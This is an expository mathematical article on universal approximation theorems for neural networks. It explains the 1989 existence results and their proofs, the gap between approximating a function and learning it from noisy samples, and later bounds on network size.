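# Universal approximation theorems and neural networks trained on noisy data

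## Approximating a function versus learning it from noisy samples

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Universal approximation theorems, which date from the late 1980s onward, show that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any desired accuracy, some network with suitable weights approximates the function to that accuracy. The theorems belong to approximation theory, which studies how well simple functions can approximate complicated ones, and they do not involve data.

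Training a network is a different problem, because the function is known only through a finite set of examples that contain errors, and an algorithm has to find the weights. In *Beyond Universal Approximation Theorems*, Kratsios, Cheng and Roy (2025) object that the classical theorems assume noiseless data and allow any choice of weights, whether or not an algorithm could find them. Many theorems and experiments address different parts of the gap between approximating a function and learning it from noisy samples. They range from a 1989 existence proof to results on transformers (the architecture behind current language models) given noisy examples in the prompt.

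### Networks, targets and samples

A network consists of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function $\rho$. Two common choices are the ReLU, $\rho(t)=\max(0,t)$, and the sigmoid, $\rho(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, which climbs smoothly from 0 to 1. In a feedforward network, as Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define it, the neurons sit in layers and each layer takes its inputs only from the layer before. The last layer skips the activation. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and a network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons computes

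$$g(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\rho(w_j\cdot x+b_j),$$

where $x$ is a list of $d$ input numbers. Each hidden neuron brings $d$ weights in $w_j$, a bias $b_j$ and an output weight $a_j$, so the network has $W=m(d+2)$ weights if biases count as weights. A hundred neurons on five inputs make 700. The activation function is what makes layers worth having: a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum, so without $\rho$ even a very deep network could produce only straight lines and flat planes.

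The target function $f$ is the true function that the network should reproduce. Its inputs lie in the cube $[0,1]^d$, which means $d$ numbers, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It might give the yield of a chemical process as $d$ settings vary. The data are $N$ pairs that follow the model

$$Y_i=f(X_i)+\xi_i .$$

The inputs $X_i$ come independently from some distribution over the cube, and the label noise $\xi_i$ is independent of the input, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Much of the theory of regression with networks starts from this model, and the survey *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a running example.

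The zero-mean assumption matters because if an instrument reads 0.1 too high every time, more data will only give a better estimate of $f+0.1$. The model also assumes that the inputs are recorded exactly.

### Uniform error and mean-square error

A network $g$ can be close to a target $f$ in two senses. The uniform error is the largest gap over all inputs, $\sup_x|g(x)-f(x)|$. The mean-square error is the average squared gap over inputs drawn from the data distribution, $\mathbb{E}[(g(X)-f(X))^2]$, and its square root is the RMS error. Classical universal approximation theorems concern the uniform error, whereas least-squares training minimises an average of squared errors over the training data.

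Suppose a network has one input, uniformly distributed on $[0,1]$, and matches $f$ exactly except on an interval of length 0.0001, where it is off by 1. The mean-square error is $1^2\times 0.0001=0.0001$, so the RMS error is 0.01, but the uniform error is 1. A real network is continuous and needs steep ramps on both sides of the interval, which change these numbers slightly. Ordinary testing would probably not find the problem, since 1,000 random test points all miss the interval about 90% of the time.

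Imaizumi (2023) notes in *Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression* that the uniform error is always at least as large as the RMS error, so a small uniform error guarantees a small average error. The spike shows that a small average error does not guarantee a small uniform error. Someone who wants good predictions on typical inputs can tolerate the spike, but Kratsios and colleagues are concerned with uses in fluid dynamics, climate science and insurance, where the rare extreme inputs are the ones of interest.

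A bound on the Lipschitz constant of the trained network turns an average guarantee into a uniform one, with some loss of accuracy. A function is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if its outputs never differ by more than $L$ times the distance between the inputs. If $f$ and $g$ both have constant $L$, their difference has constant at most $K=2L$, so a gap of height $h$ between them must shrink gradually on either side. In one dimension, away from the ends of the interval, such a gap adds at least $2h^3/(3K)$ to the mean-square error. A gap of 1 is therefore compatible with a mean-square error of 0.0001 only if $K$ is at least about 6,700. Without a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, a small mean-square error does not rule out a large gap.

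### Recovering f and predicting noisy labels

Nobody observes $f$ directly, so in practice people judge a network by its squared error on fresh noisy labels. Write this test error, or risk, as $R(g)=\mathbb{E}[(Y-g(X))^2]$ and substitute $Y=f(X)+\xi$. The square expands into three terms, and the cross term $2\,\mathbb{E}[\xi\,(f(X)-g(X))]$ vanishes because the noise has mean zero whatever the input. What remains is

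$$R(g)=\mathbb{E}[(g(X)-f(X))^2]+\sigma^2 .$$

The best possible predictor of the noisy labels is $f$ itself, and even $f$ has a test error of $\sigma^2$. If $\sigma=0.5$, the test error of a network that learns $f$ perfectly will level off at 0.25.

The noise variance $\sigma^2$ is usually unknown, so a plateau at 0.25 could be pure noise, or it could be noise of variance 0.20 plus a misfit of 0.05. Repeated measurements can separate the two, because half the average squared difference between two labels at the same input estimates $\sigma^2$ without a network.

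The identity also holds only for the mean-square error. The network with the spike has a test error of 0.2501. If the noise is Gaussian, a test set of 10,000 points estimates this error with a standard error of about 0.0035, which is 35 times the effect of the spike.

Learning theory often works with the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's training error and test error. A small gap is a much weaker result than recovering $f$, because a network that outputs 0 for every input has nearly the same training and test error but has learned nothing about $f$. Kratsios and colleagues call uniform recovery fundamentally harder than a small gap. If the test error itself falls to $\sigma^2$, however, then by the identity above the network has recovered $f$ in the mean-square sense, and only the uniform guarantee is missing.

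### Three sources of error

Fix a class $\mathcal{G}$ of networks, say all those of a certain width and depth. The training error of a network $g$ is its average squared error on the sample,

$$\hat R(g)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N (Y_i-g(X_i))^2 ,$$

and the empirical risk minimiser is the network in $\mathcal{G}$ that makes this smallest. Training aims at that network and may or may not reach it. Let $\hat g$ be the network that training actually returns. Three quantities then control how far it ends up from the target.

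- The approximation error $A=\inf_{g\in\mathcal{G}}R(g)-\sigma^2$ is the smallest mean-square error of any network in the class.
- The estimation error $E=\sup_{g\in\mathcal{G}}|R(g)-\hat R(g)|$ comes from the finite, noisy sample.
- The optimisation error $O=\hat R(\hat g)-\inf_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\hat R(g)$ is the amount by which the algorithm misses the best fit.

The inequality that joins them takes three short steps. For any network $g$ in the class, $R(\hat g)\le \hat R(\hat g)+E$ by the definition of $E$. Next, $\hat R(\hat g)\le \hat R(g)+O$ by the definition of $O$. Finally $\hat R(g)\le R(g)+E$. Chaining these, choosing the best $g$ and subtracting $\sigma^2$ gives

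$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat g(X)-f(X))^2]\le A+2E+O ,$$

where the average on the left runs over fresh inputs. This is the version in Jiao and colleagues, before they average over samples. It is a crude bound, because $E$ is a worst case over every network in the class, including ones that no training run would return, and the survey also derives a sharper form that leads to faster rates.

A universal approximation theorem bounds only $A$. If some network in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ everywhere, then $A\le\varepsilon^2$. The classical form guarantees only that $A$ shrinks towards zero as the networks grow, and gives no figure for a particular class. Larger networks also tend to increase $E$, because a bigger class has more ways to match the noise.

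Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves a one-dimensional case of universal approximation by cutting $[0,1]$ into $m$ equal intervals and using neurons that switch from 0 to 1 at the cut points. The output weight at each cut is the change in $f$ since the previous cut, so the network's output on each interval equals the value of $f$ at the interval's left end. If $f$ is $L$-Lipschitz, the uniform error is at most $L/m$. This construction uses exact values of $f$ at chosen points.

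Now suppose only noisy samples are available, spread evenly over the interval. The natural substitute is to give each interval the average of the labels that fall in it, and this is also the empirical risk minimiser for staircases with fixed cuts. Each interval holds $N/m$ labels, so the average carries noise of variance $\sigma^2m/N$, and the expected mean-square error is at most

$$\frac{L^2}{m^2}+\frac{\sigma^2 m}{N}.$$

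With $L=1$, $\sigma=0.5$ and $N=10{,}000$, a staircase network with 1,000 steps has a uniform approximation error of at most 0.001. But each step averages only ten labels, so noise alone causes an RMS error of about 0.16. With 43 steps, the bound on the approximation error is more than twenty times larger, but the total RMS error is at most about 0.04, which is close to the bound's minimum over all numbers of steps.

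Optimisation error is zero here, since computing averages is exact. It reappears when training must also choose the weights inside the activation function. The training error is then generally not convex in the weights. Petersen and Zech point out that gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the training error, may stop at a poor local minimum or a saddle point. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, by Bottou and Bousquet, added optimisation error to the older trade-off between approximation and estimation.

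Many later analyses still set the optimisation error to zero and study the empirical risk minimiser, whether or not anyone can compute it. *New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) shows that, for a noise-resistant variant of least squares, this does little harm if the training error exceeds its minimum by much less than the square of the estimation bound. *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (2026) analyses the approximation, estimation and optimisation errors for large networks trained by gradient descent.

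### The order of the quantifiers

A universal approximation theorem guarantees that for every $f$ and every $\varepsilon$, there is a network within $\varepsilon$ of $f$. A learning guarantee is about a single algorithm that must work for every $f$ in some class. For every such $f$, every $\varepsilon$ and every small $\delta$, the algorithm's output is within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, given enough samples. The probability is over the draw of the samples and any random choices in the algorithm. It cannot be 1 in general, because all the inputs might land in one corner of the cube.

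The learning guarantee requires a single algorithm that works for every target $f$, so information about $f$ can reach the algorithm only through the samples. If the algorithm could depend on $f$, the guarantee would be trivial, because the algorithm could ignore the data and output the weights of the network that the approximation theorem provides. Loose wording easily hides this difference between approximating and learning. *Known Operator Learning and Hybrid Machine Learning in Medical Imaging* (2021), a review, restates the theorem as saying that a network with one hidden layer "is able to learn any continuous function", although the formula that follows is about the existence of weights.

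The number of samples needed may depend on the particular $f$, or one number may have to suffice for the whole class. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) studies this difference for yes-or-no labels without noise. Under mild conditions, some algorithm has an error that tends to zero for every measurable target and every distribution of inputs. But for any algorithm and any rate of decrease, no matter how slow, there is a problem on which the error exceeds that rate infinitely often. So the algorithm is certain to succeed in the limit, but nobody can say in advance how much data it will need. The difference can be extreme. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (2026) constructs a family of problems on which no deterministic algorithm does better in the worst case than always answering 1/2, even though the error on each fixed problem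 falls almost exponentially with the number of samples.

In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the standard model of learning theory, the success probability $1-\delta$ applies to each target separately, so a sample that works well for one target may work badly for another. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) discusses a stricter requirement, that one draw of the sample must work for all possible targets at once. For yes-or-no labels, the same classes are learnable under either requirement.

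A single sample size can work for a whole class of functions only if the class is restricted, usually by smoothness. The minimax rate is the fastest rate at which any method, neural or not, can reduce the worst-case error over the class as the sample size $N$ grows. For targets of smoothness $s$ (roughly, the number of derivatives that stay bounded, with $s=1$ for Lipschitz functions), the minimax rate for mean-square error is $N^{-2s/(2s+d)}$. The statistician Charles Stone proved this in 1982, and *Analysis of the expected L_2 error of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (2023) uses it as its benchmark.

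For $s=1$ and $d=1$ the rate is $N^{-2/3}$, which the staircase of averages already achieves when $m$ grows in proportion to $N^{1/3}$. Halving the staircase's RMS error takes 8 times as many samples with one input, 128 times as many with five, and 4,096 times as many with ten. The number grows this quickly because the samples have to cover a cube of higher dimension. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) show in *Mathematics of Data Science* that a grid with spacing 0.01 needs 100 points to cover the unit interval and $10^{10}$ to cover a five-dimensional cube.

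## The one-hidden-layer theorem of 1989

In 1989 three groups independently proved that a network with a single hidden layer can come as close as one likes to any continuous function on a bounded region. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, worked on the cube $[0,1]^d$ with a continuous sigmoidal activation $\rho$, which means that $\rho(t)$ tends to 1 as $t\to+\infty$ and to 0 as $t\to-\infty$. It need not climb steadily in between. For every continuous target $f$ and every $\varepsilon>0$, there are a number of neurons $m$ and weights $a_j,w_j,b_j$ such that

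$$\Big|\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\rho(w_j\cdot x+b_j)-f(x)\Big|<\varepsilon\quad\text{for all }x\in[0,1]^d .$$

The guarantee is about the uniform error. Mathematicians state it by saying that the networks are dense among the continuous functions, just as fractions are dense among the real numbers.

Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, extended the result from the cube to any compact (closed and bounded) set of inputs. They allowed any non-decreasing activation that runs from 0 to 1, even one that jumps. They also proved a weaker result that covers discontinuous targets. For any measurable $f$ and any probability distribution over the inputs, some network is within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ except on a set of inputs with probability below $\varepsilon$. Cybenko proved a similar result for classification. A continuous network cannot jump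 from "no" to "yes", so it is wrong at some points near the boundary, but the total volume of those points can be arbitrarily small.

*On the Approximate Realization of Continuous Mappings by Neural Networks* (Funahashi, 1989) gave the third proof, for continuous, bounded and increasing activations. The proof starts from a formula for $f$ as an integral over infinitely many neurons, then replaces the integral with a finite sum.

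Funahashi also explained why the theorem guarantees approximation but not equality. A network of logistic sigmoids is smooth, so it cannot equal a function with a kink, such as $|x-\tfrac12|$. Kolmogorov had shown in 1957 that sums and compositions of a few one-variable functions can represent any continuous function exactly, but some of those one-variable functions depend on the function being represented. Hornik and colleagues argued that this result could not explain the success of real networks, which use the same activation for every target function.

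### Which activation functions work

The conditions on $\rho$ in the 1989 papers were much stronger than necessary. In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* (1993), Leshno, Lin and colleagues proved that a continuous activation works if and only if it is not a polynomial. Their theorem also allows many discontinuous activations, and it covers the ReLU, which none of the three 1989 results cover because it is unbounded.

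Polynomial activation functions fail because adding neurons never raises the degree of the network's output. If $\rho$ has degree $k$, then each $\rho(w\cdot x+b)$ is a polynomial of degree at most $k$ in $x$, and so is any weighted sum of such terms. With $\rho(t)=t^2$ and one input, even a network with a million neurons computes a polynomial of degree at most 2.

The other direction is easiest to see for a smooth $\rho$ and one input. Two neurons with nearby input weights can form the difference quotient

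$$\frac{\rho((w+h)x+b)-\rho(wx+b)}{h},$$

which approaches $x\,\rho'(wx+b)$ as $h$ shrinks. At $w=0$ this is $x$ times the constant $\rho'(b)$. Taking $k$ such differences gives $x^k$ times the constant $\rho^{(k)}(b)$, and because $\rho$ is not a polynomial, for each $k$ some bias $b$ makes that constant nonzero. So networks can approximate every power of $x$ and therefore every polynomial. By a classical theorem of Weierstrass, polynomials approximate every continuous function on a bounded interval. For an activation with kinks or jumps, Leshno and colleagues first smooth $\rho$ by averaging it over small shifts, and they show that networks can approximate the smoothed version too. For several inputs they use the fact that sums of functions of a single weighted sum $a\cdot x$ can approximate any continuous function. The output weights in the $k$-th difference are of order $1/h^k$, so the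 proof relies on huge terms that almost cancel.

The bias matters as well. Leshno and colleagues give the example of $\rho(t)=\sin t$. Without biases, every network $g$ is an odd function, so $g(0)=0$, and it cannot approximate the cosine on $[-1,1]$ because $\cos 0=1$. Adding biases fixes this, since $\sin(x+\pi/2)=\cos x$.

The non-polynomial condition applies to networks of fixed depth. With a squaring activation, each added layer doubles the maximum degree of the polynomials a network can compute. *Universal Approximation with Deep Narrow Networks* (Kidger and Lyons, 2019) proved that networks of fixed width and unlimited depth are universal even with polynomial activations, as long as the activation is not a straight line. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) establishes that, for a broad family of deep models, a nonlinearity that is not a straight line is both necessary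 and sufficient for universality.

### A staircase for sin(2πx)

With one input, a direct construction proves the theorem and gives the weights explicitly. The lecture notes *Universal Approximation* by Sutherland (2025) use the staircase described earlier, setting each step's height to the value of $f$ at the step's left end. For $f(x)=\sin(2\pi x)$, 126 steps are enough to keep the error within 0.05, because the slope never exceeds $2\pi$ and $2\pi/0.05\approx125.7$.

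Taking the value at the middle of each step halves the number. Cut $[0,1]$ into 63 equal intervals and let $h_j$ be the value of $f$ at the middle of the $j$-th. No point is further than $1/126$ from the middle of its interval, so the staircase is never further from $f$ than

$$2\pi\cdot\frac{1}{126}=\frac{\pi}{63}\approx 0.0499 .$$

The theorem asks for a continuous sigmoid, so each jump has to become a steep ramp. Let $\rho$ be the logistic sigmoid and

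$$g(x)=h_1+\sum_{j=1}^{62}(h_{j+1}-h_j)\,\rho\big(k(x-\tfrac{j}{63})\big),$$

where $k$ sets the steepness. The constant $h_1$ takes one neuron with input weight zero, which makes 63 neurons in all.

The ramps do not spoil the bound. Near the cut between steps $j$ and $j+1$, the network's output is essentially a mixture $(1-p)h_j+p\,h_{j+1}$, where $p$ is the output of the neuron at that cut. Consider a point at distance $t$ to the left of the cut. There $f$ is within $2\pi(\tfrac1{126}-t)$ of $h_j$ and within $2\pi(\tfrac1{126}+t)$ of $h_{j+1}$, so the mixture is off by at most

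$$2\pi\Big(\frac1{126}+(2p-1)\,t\Big).$$

To the left of the cut, $p$ is below one half, so this is no more than $\pi/63$. The same calculation works on the right. All the other cuts are at least $1/126$ away, and their neurons output almost exactly 0 or 1. Together they add at most $4e^{-k/126}$, where 4 is the total rise and fall of $\sin(2\pi x)$ over the interval. With $k=2{,}000$ that is less than a millionth, so the uniform error stays below 0.05.

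Unequal steps would do better, since 38 jumps and heights are enough if a new step begins each time $f$ has moved by 0.1. The drawback of the steep ramps is that the network's slope reaches about 50 at some cuts, compared with at most 6.3 for the target.

The same construction works for any continuous $f$ on $[0,1]$, because on a closed, bounded interval there is a single step width over which $f$ never changes by more than $\varepsilon$. It does not extend directly to several inputs. A neuron with two inputs switches along a straight line that crosses the whole square, so a step meant for one small patch also changes the output far away from it. A second hidden layer solves this problem. Some neurons in the first layer detect whether $x$ lies on the right side of each face of a small box, and a neuron in the second layer switches on only if $x$ is on the right side of every face. A network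 with one hidden layer requires a different argument.

### Cybenko's proof by contradiction

Cybenko's proof works by contradiction and does not construct a network. It assumes that one-hidden-layer networks cannot approximate some continuous function arbitrarily well. By analogy, if the combinations of a set of arrows do not fill three-dimensional space, the arrows all lie in one plane, and some nonzero arrow is perpendicular to all of them. The proof finds the corresponding nonzero "perpendicular" object for functions and then shows that it must be zero, which is a contradiction.

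Let $S$ be the set of all one-hidden-layer networks with activation $\rho$, and suppose that $S$ is not dense in the continuous functions on the cube. The functions that networks can approximate then form a proper subspace. The Hahn-Banach theorem supplies a bounded linear functional, a rule that assigns a number to each continuous function and respects sums and multiples, which is 0 on that whole subspace but not 0 everywhere. By the Riesz representation theorem, any such rule is integration against a finite signed measure $\mu$, a way of spreading positive and negative weight over the cube. Each single neuron is itself a network, so

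$$\int \rho(w\cdot x+b)\,d\mu(x)=0\quad\text{for all }w\text{ and }b,$$

although $\mu$ is not zero. Cybenko calls $\rho$ discriminatory if this can never happen, that is, if the equation for all $w$ and $b$ forces $\mu=0$. For a discriminatory activation the assumption is therefore false, and the networks are dense.

It remains to show that sigmoids are discriminatory. Fix $w$ and $b$ and look at the neuron $\rho(\lambda(w\cdot x+b)+\varphi)$ as $\lambda$ grows. As in the staircase, it becomes a sharp step. Its output tends to 1 where $w\cdot x+b>0$, to 0 where $w\cdot x+b<0$, and stays at $\rho(\varphi)$ on the dividing plane. The integral is 0 for every $\lambda$, and a standard convergence theorem lets it pass to the limit, so

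$$\mu(\text{positive side})+\rho(\varphi)\,\mu(\text{dividing plane})=0\quad\text{for every }\varphi .$$

Since $\rho(\varphi)$ takes more than one value, both measures must be 0. Every half-space therefore has measure zero.

If $\mu$ were an ordinary positive measure the proof would end here, but positive and negative weight might cancel in every half-space. To rule that out, fix the direction $w$ and subtract half-spaces from one another. Every slab between two parallel planes also has measure zero, so every step function of $w\cdot x$ integrates to 0. Step functions can approximate the sine and cosine, which gives

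$$\int \cos(w\cdot x)\,d\mu(x)=\int \sin(w\cdot x)\,d\mu(x)=0$$

for every $w$. These integrals make up the Fourier transform of $\mu$, and a finite measure whose Fourier transform is zero everywhere is itself zero.

The activation $\rho(t)=t^2$ is not discriminatory. On one input, a one-hidden-layer network with this activation can only compute polynomials of degree at most 2, and the measure with weights $+1,-3,+3,-1$ at the points $0,\tfrac13,\tfrac23,1$ integrates all of them to 0. The integral of $\sin(2\pi x)$ against this measure is about $-5.2$. The absolute values of the weights sum to 8, so every such polynomial differs from $\sin(2\pi x)$ by at least about $5.2/8=0.65$ at one of the four points.

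### Inputs without bounds

All these theorems require a compact domain. On a bounded region that isn't closed, a continuous function can grow without limit near a missing boundary point, as $1/x$ does on $(0,1]$, while a network stays bounded. On an unbounded region, a one-input network of logistic sigmoids approaches a constant as $x\to\infty$, and any constant differs from $\sin x$ by at least 1 somewhere. A ReLU network eventually becomes a straight line, which can't approximate $\sin x$ any better. The 63-neuron network above has this problem just outside its interval. Its output stays near $-0.05$ for every $x>1$, so at $x=1.25$, where $\sin(2\pi x)=1$, it is off by 1.05.

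*Noncompact uniform universal approximation* (van Nuland, 2024) shows that one hidden layer is enough to approximate, uniformly over all of $\mathbb{R}^d$, every continuous function that fades to zero far from the origin. The result holds for a range of activations that includes the logistic sigmoid and the ReLU. It is surprising for two or more inputs, because a single neuron is constant along every direction perpendicular to its weight vector $w$, and no finite network with one hidden layer fades to zero in all directions unless it is zero everywhere. The proof for two inputs starts with a ridge, a function with a bump across one direction and no change along the other, and averages many copies of it at evenly spaced angles. The copies all overlap near the origin, but only a few overlap at any point far away. Each copy is divided by the number of angles, so using more angles makes the average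 as small as desired far from the origin.

For a bounded activation with different limits on the left and right, such as the logistic sigmoid, van Nuland also showed that depth matters on unbounded domains. For any distance $D$, some network with two hidden layers is at least $D$ away from every network with one, however wide. One example uses a smoothed AND, which is close to 1 when both inputs are positive and close to 0 in the other three quadrants. Far out along a ray, each sigmoid neuron with nonzero weights approaches 0 or 1, and it approaches the other value along the opposite ray. The sum of a one-layer network's limits along two opposite rays is therefore the same for every pair, except when the rays are parallel to a line on which some neuron's input is constant. For the AND function, the sum is 1 along the diagonal through the positive quadrant and 0 along the other diagonal. A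 one-layer network must therefore be off by at least about a quarter in some quadrant, and scaling the function up increases this error in proportion. On a bounded square, a network with one hidden layer can approximate the same function as closely as desired.

### Size, weights, samples and noise

The theorem guarantees that a finite number of neurons $m$ is enough, but it sets no upper limit on $m$. Hornik and colleagues left open how many neurons a given accuracy requires. Cybenko suspected that most problems would require "astronomical numbers of terms", because the number of grid points needed to cover a space at a fixed spacing grows exponentially with its dimension.

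The theorem also doesn't give a way to find the weights. Leshno and colleagues state that their paper "does not concern learning". Cybenko's proof gives no weights, and the staircase gives them only by using the exact value of $f$ at 63 chosen points. Chong (2020) proved in *A Closer Look at the Approximation Capabilities of Neural Networks* that even if the input weights are drawn at random from a suitable range, then with probability 1 there are biases and output weights that bring the network within $\varepsilon$ of $f$, given enough neurons. Chong adds that this doesn't show whether such a model can learn.

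For noisy data, the theorem's most important omission is that it contains neither the sample size $N$ nor the noise level $\sigma$. It concerns the exact target $f$ and requires only that $f$ be continuous. Given $N$ noisy labels at distinct inputs, joining neighbouring points with straight lines produces a continuous function that passes through every label, and the theorem guarantees a network within $\varepsilon$ of that function just as it does for $f$. Hornik and colleagues proved a sharper version, in which a network with $N$ hidden neurons can exactly match any $N$ values at any $N$ distinct inputs, even if the values are pure noise.

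Suppose the 63-neuron staircase network uses a single noisy measurement of $f$ at the same point, with Gaussian noise of $\sigma=0.5$, in place of each exact height $h_j$. The network then fits all 63 labels almost perfectly, but its RMS distance from $f(x)=\sin(2\pi x)$ is typically about 0.5, and its uniform error exceeds 1 with probability about 95%. The same class of networks contains an approximation within 0.05 of $f$, but universality gives no reason to prefer that approximation to the network that fits the noisy labels.

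### From universality to learning

The theorem does not show that networks can learn any task through training, though people often infer this from it. Sutherland points out that decision trees, which sort inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions, can also approximate any continuous function, yet hardly anyone concludes that decision trees can do anything. Polynomials and staircase functions are universal approximators too, and the same inference would imply that fitting polynomials of ever higher degree learns any task.

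Universality can prevent learning guarantees. For any yes-or-no labeling of a finite set of inputs, a universal class contains a function whose sign matches the labels. Sutherland notes that this rules out PAC learning of yes-or-no labels over the whole class. However many samples there are, the labels at the remaining inputs could still be yes or no, so no single sample size works for every target. A standard remedy is to limit the network's size and let it grow slowly with the data. Hornik and colleagues mention this approach, known as the method of sieves, and cite work by White that uses it to prove that networks can learn the approximations consistently. The guarantee then comes from the restriction on size and the assumptions about the data.

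Hornik and colleagues concluded from universality that if a network fails in an application, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or a relation between input and output that is not deterministic. Noisy labels fall under the third cause and a limited sample under the first, so universality does not rule out the difficulties of training on noisy data.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) object to the inference as it appears in the debate about artificial general intelligence. They consider the argument that if intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, a large enough network can represent it. They reply that the theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, not that gradient-based training on finite data will find them. This is correct and enough to defeat the inference. They also concede that the theorem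 shows representational capacity is not the bottleneck.

Their other two restrictions limit learning from data more than they limit the theorem. One is that the theorem needs a fixed function on a compact domain, whereas natural systems have open and shifting domains. But a program that reads text of bounded length has only finitely many possible inputs, and a finite set is compact. A uniform approximation on that set holds for any distribution of inputs, so it still holds when different inputs become common. Such a shift does affect a network that has learned from samples, because training may have included few of the inputs that later become common.

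Landgrebe and Smith also object that there may be no stable target mapping. Adding the date or the preceding history to the input can sometimes restore one. That makes representation possible again, but each long history may occur only once in the data, which makes learning harder.

Landgrebe and Smith want to prove a much stronger claim, that no machine will ever have general intelligence. The gap in the argument from universality does not support this claim, because a conclusion can be true even if an argument for it fails. The approximation theorem also implies nothing about which tasks are learnable. The universal-learning result of Bousquet and colleagues supports a version of "can learn any task", but it assumes independent samples from one fixed distribution.

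Landgrebe and Smith reject this assumption about sampling for human behaviour because they consider it non-ergodic, meaning that averages along one history need not match averages over many possible histories. They illustrate non-ergodicity with a gamble, taken from the physicist Ole Peters, that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Expected wealth grows by 5% a round, but almost every player's wealth shrinks by about 5% a round in the long run. A learner could still easily estimate the rule from data, because the multipliers are independent draws from a fixed distribution, so non-ergodicity alone does not prevent learning. Landgrebe and Smith say that the example does not carry over to real complex systems, which in their view lack this kind of regularity. Their impossibility claim depends on that premise about the world, which a theorem about continuous functions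 on compact sets can neither support nor refute.

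## How large the network must be, and when its weights are stable

The 1989 theorem gives no bound on the size of the network. Later work does for targets with a known Lipschitz constant, and the bound depends on how the weights may vary with the target. If $f$ has Lipschitz constant 1 on the cube $[0,1]^d$, about $\varepsilon^{-d}$ weights are enough for a uniform error of $\varepsilon$, and extremely deep networks need only about $\varepsilon^{-d/2}$. The deep networks need fewer weights because each weight stores a huge amount of information. Such weights cannot vary continuously with $f$, which is a serious problem when the observed values of $f$ contain errors.

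### One spike per grid point

Yarotsky (2018), in *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks*, starts from a construction that does for several inputs what the staircase does for one. Lay a grid with spacing $1/n$ over the cube. Above each grid point, place a spike, a continuous piecewise linear function $\varphi$ that equals 1 at that point and 0 at every other grid point. Multiply each spike by the value of $f$ at its grid point and add them up:

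$$g(x)=\sum_{k} f(k/n)\,\varphi(nx-k).$$

A spike is the minimum of $d(d+1)$ linear functions, cut off at 0. ReLU neurons compute minima exactly, because $\min(a,b)=a-\max(0,a-b)$, so the number of weights per spike depends only on $d$. The spikes sum to 1 everywhere, so the output at $x$ is a weighted average of values of $f$ at grid points within $\sqrt d/n$ of $x$, and the error is at most $\sqrt d/n$. There are $(n+1)^d$ spikes, so an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^{-d}$ weights, ignoring factors that depend on $d$.

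Fewer grid points are enough when $f$ has $s$ bounded derivatives. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, replaced the constant $f(k/n)$ with a Taylor polynomial around each grid point, and needed about $\varepsilon^{-d/s}\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ weights. The logarithm is the price of multiplication, which ReLU networks can only approximate. Let $\tau_1$ be a tooth that rises from 0 to 1 at $x=\tfrac12$ and falls back to 0 at $x=1$. Feeding the tooth into itself $j-1$ times gives a sawtooth $\tau_j$ with $2^{j-1}$ teeth, and

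$$x^2\approx x-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\tau_j(x)}{4^j}$$

with an error of at most $2^{-2m-2}$. Nine levels bring the error below one in a million. A ReLU network with one hidden layer needs more than 350 neurons for the same accuracy, because each neuron adds at most one linear piece and a straight line misses $x^2$ by at least $h^2/8$ somewhere on an interval of length $h$. Products then follow from $xy=\tfrac12((x+y)^2-x^2-y^2)$.

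### Many bits in each weight

Yarotsky's 2018 paper reduces the number of weights needed for Lipschitz functions from $\varepsilon^{-d}$ to $\varepsilon^{-d/2}$ using bit extraction, which Bartlett, Maiorov and Meir had introduced in 1998. A network with about $W$ weights starts with a spike approximation on a coarse grid of about $W$ points, then corrects the remaining error on a finer grid of about $W^2$ points. Each of the roughly $W$ patches around the coarse points therefore contains about $W$ fine points. Storing one correction per weight would take about $W^2$ weights, so the deep network stores all the corrections for a patch in a single weight.

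To do this, round the remaining error at each fine grid point to a whole multiple of a small step $\lambda$, which is proportional to the fine spacing. Since $f$ is Lipschitz, the rounded values at neighbouring points differ by $-1$, 0 or 1 steps. Adding 1 turns each difference into a digit 0, 1 or 2, and the digits $B_1,B_2,\dots$ of one patch become a single number in base 3,

$$b=\sum_t 3^{-t}B_t .$$

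To compute an output, the network finds the patch that contains $x$ and selects its weight $b$. It then extracts the digits of $b$ one at a time. Multiplying by 3 moves the next digit in front of the point, and subtracting that digit leaves the rest for the next step. Each step takes a few layers, and all patches share the same decoder. The network is $2d+10$ neurons wide, and its depth grows in proportion to $W$.

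If we compare only the exponents and ignore constant factors, the spike network needs about $10^{10}$ weights for $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and the deep one needs about $10^5$. In Yarotsky's proof, the deep network's error bound includes a dimension-dependent factor of about $3.5\times10^8$ for $d=10$, so $10^5$ is not an estimate of an actual network's size.

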